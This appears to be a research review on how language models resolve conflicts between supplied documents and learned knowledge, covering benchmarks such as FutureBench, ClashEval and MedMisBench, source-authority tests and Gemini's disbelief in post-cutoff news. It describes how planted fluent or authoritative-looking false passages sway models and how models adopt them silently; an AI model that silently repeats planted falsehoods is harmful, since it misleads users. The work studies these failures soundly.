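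The outcome depends heavily on the two starting probabilities:

| Prior probability of the event | Probability that the documents are staged | Probability of the event after reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

With the same 5% suspicion, a model would accept a report that a government had lost a close vote but reject a report of something very unusual, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. This kind of disbelief would therefore mostly affect major, unexpected news, where a wrong answer probably matters most.

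Evidence can still help if staged material would be unlikely to include it. If the model finds something that genuine material would certainly contain but staged material would contain only one time in ten, the probability that the event happened rises from 0.16 to about 0.66. The search tool may have helped in this way in Karpathy's test, since it is harder for a user to fake Google's search results than to paste in a fake article. In the February cases, the suspicion extended to the search results, so they could do much less to remove it.

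The arithmetic in the example is correct, so if a model like this reaches a false conclusion, the error is in its starting probabilities. A 5% chance that the documents are staged may be too low for the artificial settings in which developers train and test models, but it is far too high when an ordinary person asks about the news. This would be an effect of distribution shift, since a level of suspicion that was accurate for the training distribution would be inaccurate in everyday use.

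### How often models call real news fake

Research on fake-news detection gives some error rates, though not for the situation in the Gemini reports. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four models genuine articles and asked whether each was real or fake. The articles came from GossipCop, part of a fake-news dataset from 2020, so the events were years older than the models. Lai compared 1,421 entertainment stories with 379 hard-news stories, such as those about court cases and official investigations. The models saw only the text and couldn't search.

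DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 17.5% of the real entertainment stories as fake, against 7.4% of the real hard news. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no meaningful difference between the two kinds of news. Gemini 3 Flash belongs to the same family as Gemini 3 Pro, the model in the reports, so its low rate suggests that a general tendency to classify news as fake doesn't explain the reported cases. The low rate also fits the view that later dates matter. But Flash and Pro are different models, and asking a model whether an article is real may produce different behaviour from asking it to edit the article.

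The gossipy style of entertainment news doesn't seem to explain the errors. When Lai had 50 of the entertainment stories rewritten as hard news, the share that DeepSeek called fake stayed at 10%, while GPT-5.2's share rose from 22% to 32%. The rewriting also cut the average length by about 40%, so the loss of names and details may explain GPT-5.2's increase. Lai then read the explanations that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 of their errors. About 41% treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. About 32% treated entertainment journalism itself as unreliable, including a few that also fit the first pattern. These percentages are rough, because one person coded the explanations and they were a convenience sample. Calling a story fake because it can't be verified is still a clear mistake, since a report of a divorce can be true even if a reader can't confirm it from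 one article.

Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 errors, without a detectable loss in its ability to catch fake stories. The same instruction corrected only 3 of 33 GPT-5.2 errors and turned 7 correct judgements into errors. DeepSeek also changed 94 of its verdicts when Lai repeated the original question for the 249 real entertainment stories it had called fake, even though the software was set to always choose the most probable token. A single verdict on one article is therefore poor evidence of what a model will do next time.

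Search doesn't necessarily reduce this kind of error. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One copy of the model examined a video's frames, on-screen text and transcript for signs of manipulation. A second copy wrote search queries and judged the video using the results. A small trained network then combined the two verdicts. The researchers tested the system on Chinese videos from Douyin and Kuaishou and English videos from TikTok.

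Luo and colleagues conclude that the first checker is too sceptical of unusual but genuine events. They base this on a single case, a Chinese video about a real accident in which a construction worker fell onto a steel rod that went in at his armpit and came out at the back of his head. The first checker called the accident highly improbable. The second searched for it in English, found no credible report and concluded the story was probably invented.

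In their counts, the checker with search called genuine videos fake more often than the one without. Among the genuine Chinese videos, the checker without search called 14 of 238 fake (6%), and the one with search called 95 fake (40%). Among the genuine English videos, they called 72 of 200 (36%) and 101 of 200 (about 50%) fake, respectively. The checker with search also caught more of the fakes, so it called more videos fake overall. The counts don't separate unusual events from ordinary ones, so they can't show how much the strangeness of an event contributed.

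In the construction accident case, the model treated the lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened, which may help explain the search-based errors. Luo and colleagues point out that local outlets may have used different words, that English-language media may not have covered the accident, and that the system excluded anything published after the original fact-check. A search for a major event in its first few minutes could also fail because few outlets have reported it yet.

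## Which answer wins when a document contradicts what the model learned

A knowledge conflict arises when the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) supports another. Gemini's reasoning about forged articles and simulated search results was an unusual response to such a conflict. In most experiments, models readily accept the document's answer, even when researchers made it up.

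### The standard experiment

Researchers usually create the conflict themselves, so that they know which answer is right and can show every model the same passage. The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a question without any document, such as what the capital of the Kingdom of France is, and record the model's answer (Paris).
2. Write a passage that supports a different answer, such as Néma, a town in Mauritania.
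3. Ask the question again with the passage in the context.
4. Classify the new answer as the learned one, the planted one, some other answer or an abstention.

Without the first step, researchers can't tell whether the planted answer displaced something the model knew or filled a gap.

Many studies summarise the result as a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

p_o is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute from the passage. Suppose a model keeps its answer on 30 questions out of 100, gives the substitute on 50 and writes something else on 20. The ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. False-answer adoption is 50%, because it is measured over all 100 questions. A low ratio doesn't always mean that a model gave up something it knew. As *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points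 out, the lowest ratios include questions whose original answer the model may never have known.

### Early results, from 2021 to 2024

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In a passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The model was T5, a text generator of that period, which they had trained further on question-answering data. Their first step differed slightly from the one above because they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage.

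T5 trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and in up to 75% when trained on news questions instead. Many of its remaining answers matched neither. Larger versions gave the original answer more often. On questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, the memorisation ratio rose from below 15% with 60 million weights to at least 50% with 11 billion.

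Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. Instead of editing an existing text, they had ChatGPT write a fluent passage for each planted answer, and a separate classifier checked that the passage supported the answer. The models then chose between their learned answer, the planted answer and "Uncertain". On PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and creative works, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2 when two passages supported the planted answer.

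The models kept their learned answers much more often when the context also contained a passage supporting those answers. GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4% with one passage on each side, and was still 50.3% when two passages supported the planted answer and only one supported the learned one. The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4 but strongly affected Llama 2 7B, whose ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its learned answer came first and 82.8% when it came second.

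*ClashEval* (2024) tests models with both false documents that contradict a correct answer and true documents that contradict a wrong one. When only the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer in 31.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 60.8%. When only the document was right, the two models adopted its answer about equally often, in 90.1% and 90.3% of cases. Models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own and the more confident they were in their own.

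### Why the rates differ so much

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that these researchers were studying different situations. With a single document, the result depends mainly on how coherent the document is. When the model's own answer is also an option, the result depends on how well the model knows the fact. An instruction about which source to use can override both factors.

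On this account, T5 resisted because swapping names leaves clues that the passage was altered. In one passage used by Xie and colleagues, London is the capital of the USA but the Washington Monument still stands there. The best evidence for the account comes from their tests of the same models on both name-swapped and fluent passages. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 tended to keep their learned answers when names were swapped but mostly adopted the planted answers when the passages were fluent.

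Incoherence can't explain all of T5's behaviour. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training data, its memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers had appeared in training. The test passages were as clumsy as before, so T5 had learned to follow them. On questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the ratio was only 1.5% even before the change. Much of the resistance at that model size therefore came from answers T5 had just practised. Jeripity Venkata summarises the 2021 result as 47%, but the original ratios range from 1.5% to over 50%, so no single figure represents the result well.

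The number of passages may matter too. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models which read many passages gave memorised answers 2–15% of the time when every passage contained the swapped-in answer, which is low for edited text. When only some passages contained it, the models tended towards the original answer.

Jeripity Venkata's own experiments used only single blunt sentences as passages, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, so they didn't vary coherence. With such a sentence placed before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Claude had answered only 52.0% of the questions correctly without a document, so in nearly half of the cases the false answer didn't replace a correct one. However, Claude still gave the false answer 98.7% of the time when the question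 was about one of the best-known subjects.

Some models resisted the false answer when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn and the user then supplied the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In these two-turn conversations, GPT-5.5's adoption rate fell to 84.0% overall, with 94.6% for obscure subjects and 71.0% for well-known ones. DeepSeek V3 adopted the false answer in 53.4% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96.0%. Telling GPT-5.5 in a single message that it had previously given an answer had almost no effect.

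The instruction had the largest effect. All five models gave the document's false answer every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the same document still in the context, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6% and Gemini in 11.8%. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 followed this instruction less reliably, giving the false answer in 50.6% and 70.8% of cases. The effect of instructions probably explains part of the gap between the early studies, because Xie and colleagues had instructed their models to answer from the supplied evidence. Their models' high rate of adopting that evidence may have resulted as much from the instruction as from the evidence itself.

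Newer models still appear to resist passages with swapped names more than they resist fluent passages. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) replaced correct answers with randomly generated names and reports that GPT-4o-mini overrode the passage in 47.1% of conflicts. The rates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were 34.9% with 1.5 billion weights, 33.1% with 7 billion and 42.5% with 72 billion. The paper concludes that larger models and commercial ones depend more on what they already know.

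These rates probably overstate how often the models gave the learned answer. The method counts an override when the true answer keeps an average probability per token above 0.05, but a model could give the true answer 0.06 and still write the planted name. The larger models also knew more of the answers, so they had more chances to override the document. They may also have recognised the random names as forgeries, as the paper acknowledges.

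The same work measures how much a correct passage helps, using a score called normalised context utilisation:

$$\text{NCU} = \frac{S_{\text{prior}} - S_{\text{post}}}{S_{\text{prior}}}$$

The score is the fraction by which a passage reduces S, the model's average loss per token on the correct answer. If S falls from 2.0 to 0.2, the passage has removed 90% of the uncertainty and the score is 0.9. The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator and limits the score to between 0 and 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.777, and the smallest Qwen model scored 0.864. The small model isn't necessarily better at using the passage, because a model that already knows the answer has almost no uncertainty to remove, and even a slight drop in confidence takes its score to zero.

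All these experiments use passages constructed for the test. Other studies, such as *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), use text that people wrote for their own purposes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes DRUID, a set of real documents for checking claims. Augenstein's group found that conflicts are rare in retrieved text and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject the context. A 47% override rate with invented names is therefore a poor guide to everyday retrieval.

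### True and false reports of later events

The early experiments used facts that the model might have learned. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) extended the method to events after the cutoff. It uses 3,629 English questions from TiEBe, the collection based on Wikipedia's lists of notable events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the models tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models.

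Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length for each question. One supported the right answer, one supported a planted false answer, and one left the question open. The researchers first asked each model the questions without a passage. The models correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about the later events, so most of these facts were new to them and a passage had no correct learned answer to displace.

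The main prompt, Baseline, told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge. It warned that the passage might be wrong and asked for whichever answer the model believed, or an abstention if neither source was enough. A second prompt, Verify, told the model to base its answer primarily on the passage, to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if it was unreliable.

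| Model | False-answer adoption, earlier events: Baseline → Verify | False-answer adoption, later events: Baseline → Verify | Accuracy with true passage, later events: Baseline → Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 94.1% → 94.0% | 86.6% → 82.4% |
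| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about earlier events and 92.0% of those about later ones. Having learned the right answer gives a model some basis for rejecting a false passage. For a new fact, the model has only the passage, and the true and false passages here were designed to look alike.

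In the Baseline results for later events, the models showed almost no ability to tell true passages from false ones. Claude 3.7 gave the passage's answer 71.6% of the time whether the passage was true or false. Four of the other five models gave the passage's answer more often when the passage was false than when it was true. Gemini wrote each false passage to assert the planted claim, so it may have stated the planted answers more directly than the true ones.

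### How a request to check can make answers worse

All five models tested adopted false answers about earlier events more often under Verify. When asked about Joe Biden's nominee for health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, correctly named Xavier Becerra without a passage. Given a passage that named Julian Castro, it still answered Becerra under Baseline but answered Castro under Verify. Across the earlier events, 976 of its answers changed to the planted one under Verify, and six changed away from it.

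The same prompt made models abstain when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about earlier events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, and 97.5% of the answers that were no longer correct were abstentions. Sometimes both errors occurred on the same question. When asked which group two members of Congress tried to form in 2021, o4-mini correctly answered the America First Caucus under Baseline, whether the passage was true or false. Under Verify, it abstained with the true passage and gave the planted answer, "Freedom First Caucus", with the false one.

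Lai and Huang tested which part of Verify was responsible by using a prompt that gave the passage priority but didn't ask for a check. On 902 of the later questions, this prompt raised the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%, compared with 95.6% under Verify. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 90.7% to 96.7% with passage priority alone, but fell to 79.2% with Verify. In all five models tested, giving the passage priority increased the rate, and Verify's rate was somewhat lower than that of priority alone. The prompts also differ in wording, so the whole effect can't be attributed to either instruction from these comparisons.

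Checking a passage helps a model little if the passage is false but relevant, consistent and well written. In 31 cases, o4-mini answered correctly without a passage and under Baseline, but gave the false answer under Verify. When the researchers asked it again and told it to state what it knew and whether the passage agreed, it still gave the false answer in 27 of the 31 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or a conflict.

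Another prompt, Adversarial-Aware, warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On earlier events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost under Verify, depending on the model, and accuracy with true passages stayed within one percentage point of Baseline. For later events, the researchers tested this prompt only on o4-mini, where it reduced false-answer adoption from 82.3% to 75.2% but also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. The improvement was probably small because o4-mini had no knowledge of these events to prioritize.

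FutureBench presents each passage without a publisher, an author or a competing account, so the results can't show how a model would treat a named newspaper or an official order. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers. GPT-5.1's judgements matched 92.0% of Gemini's in a sample of 200, but no person settled the disagreements. Some questions from the later period also concern old facts, such as which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

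### When caution is worth its cost

Whether a more cautious prompt helps depends on how many of the passages are false. For Claude 3.7, the cautious Verify prompt reduced the adoption of false answers on later events by 10.7 points, but it also reduced accuracy with true passages by 15.6 points. If 10 of every 100 passages are false, Verify prevents about one false answer (10 × 0.107) and loses about 14 correct ones (90 × 0.156).

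Let q be the share of false passages, and let r be the cost of adopting a false answer divided by the cost of losing a correct one. Verify pays if 10.7qr is greater than 15.6(1 − q), or:

$$q > \frac{15.6}{15.6 + 10.7r}$$

If a false answer and a lost correct one do equal harm, r is 1 and more than about 59% of the passages have to be false. If a false answer does five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 23%. With only 10% false passages, a false answer would have to do about 13 times as much harm. That may be realistic for a question about the dose of a medicine, but hardly for one about a football result.

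When errors are weighted equally, the threshold is about 62% for Llama 4 Maverick and 81% for DeepSeek-V3. Verify is never worthwhile for o4-mini because it made both results worse. With Adversarial-Aware, o4-mini's threshold is about 26%. These calculations exclude passages that don't contain the answer. Abstaining is correct for those passages, so a cautious prompt could help more there.

### Facts that can change

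A well-informed reader would treat a surprising report about a footballer's club differently from one about his birthplace, because only the club can change. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether models make this distinction.

The study took 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as team memberships and political offices, from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. It added a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces and native languages. Qwen-3-14B wrote a short true passage and a short false one for each fact. Ideally, a model would accept a report that the baseball player Juan Soto had moved to the New York Mets, which was one of the changed facts, but reject a false report about where he was born.

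The six reasoning models mostly accepted what a passage said, whether it was a true update or a false claim about a stable fact. They gave the updated answer in 51.5% to 83.2% of cases and the false one in 57.8% to 94.0%. Every model except GPT-OSS-120B accepted false claims more often than true updates. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 63.7% of the updates and 57.8% of the false claims. The models often didn't know the stable facts without a passage, but the researchers found that knowing the answer made little difference to whether a model accepted the context.

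When a model failed to give the updated answer, it usually didn't give its original one either. GPT-OSS-20B gave the updated answer in 51.5% of cases and its original answer in 10.1%. Across the six models, the share of original answers ranged from 5.3% to 19.1%. A missed update is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on what it had learned, because it may have abstained or written something else.

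Wallat and colleagues also used a language model to check the written reasoning for statements about whether a fact could change. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning included such statements in 79.0% of cases with false claims about stable facts, but used them to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. With true updates, the figures were 90.9% and 62.9%. Qwen-3-8B identified a conflict in only 16.8% of the cases with false claims, although it had answered half of those questions correctly without a passage.

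Telling the models to consider whether the answer could change helped some of them handle updates. GPT-OSS-20B's score on updates rose from 51.5% to 71.6% with this instruction, and to 63.8% when the prompt instead stated today's date and the model's cutoff. Neither prompt protected it against false claims about stable facts, which it adopted 58.6% of the time at baseline, 59.1% with the dates and 62.7% with the instruction. Reasoning about change seems to have made the model more likely to accept updates but no better at rejecting errors.

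Augenstein reports that in tests with the dataset DynamicQA, manipulated passages persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that change often, which is the reverse of what a user would want. Wallat and colleagues found that models accepted false passages to a similar degree for both kinds of fact. The results may differ because DynamicQA tracks how far a passage shifts the probabilities of possible answers, while Wallat and colleagues recorded the answer the model gave.

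### Credulity in experiments and disbelief in reported cases

These experiments seem to conflict with Gemini's refusal to accept that it was 2025, most likely because planted answers are usually plausible. When Wallat and colleagues needed a false answer about a baseball player, for example, they asked for a different team in the same league. A model that considered all thirty major-league teams equally likely would give each a probability of about 3%. With the 5% suspicion of staging from the earlier Bayes example, one report would raise that to about 87%. With the same suspicion, an event that started at 0.1% reached only 16%.

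Experiments with implausible answers fit this explanation. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name or place, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions it had seen in training. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, some of the false claims that Llama 4 Maverick resisted were historically impossible, such as the claim that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. In *ClashEval*, too, models accepted errors less often the more extreme they were. Rejecting implausible claims improves the score in all these tests because the claims are false, but it leads to an error when something startling has really happened.

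A model may also resist contradicting evidence more once it has given its own answer. In a two-turn test, GPT-5.5 did so, especially on well-known subjects. This could help explain Karpathy's test, in which Gemini 3 had already rejected the year 2025 before it received most of the evidence. The approximate date is probably among the facts most firmly established in training text, so a model that has just stated the wrong year may be unusually hard to correct. But Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little of this resistance in the two-turn test, so it's unclear whether the explanation applies to the Gemini cases.

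The difference between new and changed facts probably explains less. Most of the later events in FutureBench were new facts, while Gemini's errors about the date and current products were answers that had once been right. If changed facts were enough to cause disbelief, the models that Wallat and colleagues tested should have kept their old answers much more often. But those changes were mostly routine, and a player's transfer doesn't give a model reason to doubt its whole understanding of the present.

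The experiments and the reports also record different things. Lai and Huang counted only final answers. In the February 2026 cases, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that its search results might be simulated but then usually answered sensibly from them. FutureBench would have counted those answers as correct without recording the doubt. The published cases were also selected because they were strange, and users could collect such cases even from a model that accepted 95% of true reports.

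To test directly whether surprise is the main reason models reject a report, researchers could give the same models true reports of startling and ordinary events from after the training cutoff, along with equally surprising false reports. They would score the reasoning separately from the final answer and vary whether the model had already committed to an answer. If surprise is the main cause, models should reject the startling reports more often, whether or not they are true.

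## Whether models give primary and authoritative sources more weight

The passages in FutureBench don't include a publisher or author, but people usually know where a document comes from, and they trust some sources more than others. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a case about German tenancy law in a test of models trained before the law changed. In February 2025, a tenant objects by email to a notice to leave his flat, and the landlord rejects the objection because it has no handwritten signature. Section 574b of the German Civil Code has accepted email since 1 January 2025, but before then the law required a handwritten signature.

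A careful reader who remembers the old rule and comes across the new text would check that it is authentic, for instance by finding it in the official gazette, and that it applied in February 2025. If both are true, they would give up the old rule, however well they remembered it. The statute is a primary source, a document from the body that acted, so it settles what the rule is. Other primary sources are less conclusive. A court filing, for example, is good evidence of what one side alleged, but the allegation may be false.

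Official wording, a seal or a case number is weaker evidence than a document's origin, because a forger can copy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of genuine court orders and 90% of forged ones carry a seal. By Bayes' rule, a seal then multiplies the odds that an order is genuine by only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). If a reader can find a matching copy on the court's own website for 95% of genuine orders and 1% of forged ones, finding that copy multiplies the odds by 95. A model that receives only pasted text can't look for the copy, so it has to judge the document by its appearance and any label attached to it.

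### How models rank labelled sources

Models do respond to labels. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and no model could have learned the answer in training. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added invented sources:

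$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

A positive value means the model preferred the source given for answer A to the source given for the other answer. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either private individuals or social media accounts. Government agencies came first in the combined ranking.

Repetition reversed this order. When two social media accounts contradicted a government agency in separate tables, every model favoured the accounts, and preference shifted towards them by an average of 34 percentage points. Showing one account's table twice shifted it by 30 points, but naming both accounts in a single table shifted it by only 6. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources that agreed. On the web, a false claim copied across many sites could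 outweigh the one official page that contradicts it.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, used whole documents instead of tables. GPT-4o wrote them about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the styles of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site and rambling texts with no author. Each document had a source label, and the prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources. The test has three tasks:

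- Only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know.
- A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, such as an agency's budget, and the model should give the reliable one.
- The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out facts that appear only in the unreliable one.

The table shows the error rates when the unreliable document was an unattributed text and the reliable one, if any, was in the style of Britannica.

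| Model | Unattributed text alone | Contradiction with Britannica | Summary with Britannica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always gave Britannica's figure when it had both figures, but it repeated the unattributed one every time it had no other. It could evidently tell which source was better, but it didn't require a source to meet a minimum standard. The summaries were harder, probably because the two documents contained different facts instead of contradictory ones, so the models didn't have to choose between them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a fan-fiction story in its reasoning as creative writing and not a factual source, but its summary still named a grant programme that appeared only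 in the story.

A model that favours the more reliable source may also decline to answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites and planted a contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give Reuters' version in 24% of cases, mostly because it declined to answer (22% of cases). It seldom gave the other site's version. When the researchers asked for an explanation, it often described Reuters as more trustworthy but still declined to answer.

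All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Unlike in the tenant's case, the models tested had no memory of the disputed facts, and the better source was never out of date. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest studying outdated sources in future work.

### Official wording on false claims

If models give official sources more weight, a false claim should mislead them more often when it appears to come from one. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested this with 10,932 medical questions. They added a false sentence supporting a wrong answer and counted how many correct answers became wrong. They randomly presented the sentence as a plain statement, a patient's belief, or part of an authoritative document such as a guideline or discharge note.

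Across 11 model configurations, 69.5% of correct answers became wrong when the claim was presented as authoritative, 65.2% when it was stated plainly, and 18.5% when it was presented as a patient's belief. Compared with the plain statement, the official framing raised the rate by only about four points, while attributing the claim to a patient lowered it by 47. Models seem to discount personal claims heavily but to treat an unattributed statement almost like an official one. Part of the drop for patient claims may come from the wording, since a model can accept that a patient believes something without accepting that it is true.

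Looking for outside evidence helped the stronger of two models. On a set of very difficult expert questions, the false sentence changed 81.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers without search, but only 16.1% with a system that searched the web and checked sources. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate with search was still 40.7%. These questions concern established medicine, so the web already contains material that contradicts the false sentence. A forged order about an event from an hour ago would be much harder to check.

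Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied a different sign of authority, statistical precision. Six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated a figure, and then gave their own estimate. In the most relevant version, one source disagreed with the other three. Its influence is:

$$SPI = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenter's figure and c is the average of the others. A value of 0 means the model followed the majority, and 1 means it followed the dissenter completely.

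In one discussion, the majority put a company's customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49%. The analyst reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, but with the study's sample of 2,400 it should be about 4 points wide. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious, but it still settled on an estimate of 52–55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

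A dissenter gained a lot of influence over the models by describing a plausible method, and more by adding valid statistics. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Technical jargon from the wrong field added almost nothing, so models don't accept every imitation of expertise.

All six models found the error in the retention figures in at least 95% of reviews when they reviewed the claim by itself. In a marketing example with an impossibly small p-value, none found the error in more than 23% of reviews, so the models may have lacked the skill to catch it. Giving them a checklist of the exact errors to look for didn't solve the problem. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's index by 0.45 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.30 when they were valid.

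### Silent and flagged adoption

A model that follows a false document does less harm if it warns the user that the document conflicts with what it learned. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Faculty AI, measured how often models give this warning. The researchers started with 150 exam questions on health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so the documents contradicted material the models had learned.

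For each question, a language model wrote a text supporting a wrong answer. That text was then rewritten as a casual LinkedIn post, an encyclopedia-style article (the medium version) and a formal research paper. One question concerns a man with a stab wound and blood pressing on his heart. The right treatment is to drain the blood from around the heart, but the documents recommend draining the space around the lungs. The medium version cites a real authority, the American College of Surgeons' trauma manual, despite giving the wrong treatment.

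A multiple-choice test used only the medium versions, along with conflicts from two older benchmarks. The models had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences. On all but one question set, they chose the document's answer in most cases. Only about a third of responses flagged the conflict, and GPT-5.4 flagged it most often.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways of following the false document. In silent adoption, which was more common, the model gives the document's answer without noting a conflict. In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict but gives the document's answer anyway. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B did this most. Flagged adoption at least gives the user a reason to check the answer, if the warning is in the part of the response they can see.

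Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justification. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so when a model mentions the conflict only there, users see the same thing as in silent adoption. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged far more conflicts in its justification than in its reasoning.

Models that flagged a conflict in the justification were much more likely to keep their original answer. An obviously false document would lead to both, so this doesn't show that flagging causes resistance. In the study's realistic writing tasks, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25% as the documents became more plausible. Models therefore gave the fewest warnings about the errors that users would find hardest to spot.

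The writing tasks also varied the stakes. A low-stakes request was for help with personal study notes on chest injuries, and a high-stakes one was for help with an emergency department's treatment protocol. Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 carried out fewer of the high-stakes requests, and the rate of flagging was similar at both levels. The formality of the evidence mainly affected Sonnet 5, which carried out fewer requests as the documents became more formal. The more formal documents also contained more false detail, which may explain the drop.

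Every conflicting document in this study was false, so models were always right to resist it. A model that rejected everything that contradicted its memory would do very well, but it would also reject the new German tenancy rule. The control documents were true, but they supported answers the models already gave. The study therefore can't show whether a model that resists false documents would accept a true one that corrects it.

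### Whether a document is still in force

An authentic document can mislead if a later one has replaced it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models catch this, using 48 cases in which one RFC had replaced another. RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards. To judge answers that cited these RFCs, the models consulted a record of which had replaced which. When the record was correct, they caught nearly every outdated citation.

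The researchers then removed 24 of the links from the record. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but only one with the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. The models could often identify the replacements from the texts, but apparently treated a missing link as proof that the old document was still valid. Warning the three commercial models that the record was incomplete restored most of the detections they had lost, but also brought back false alarms about documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced.

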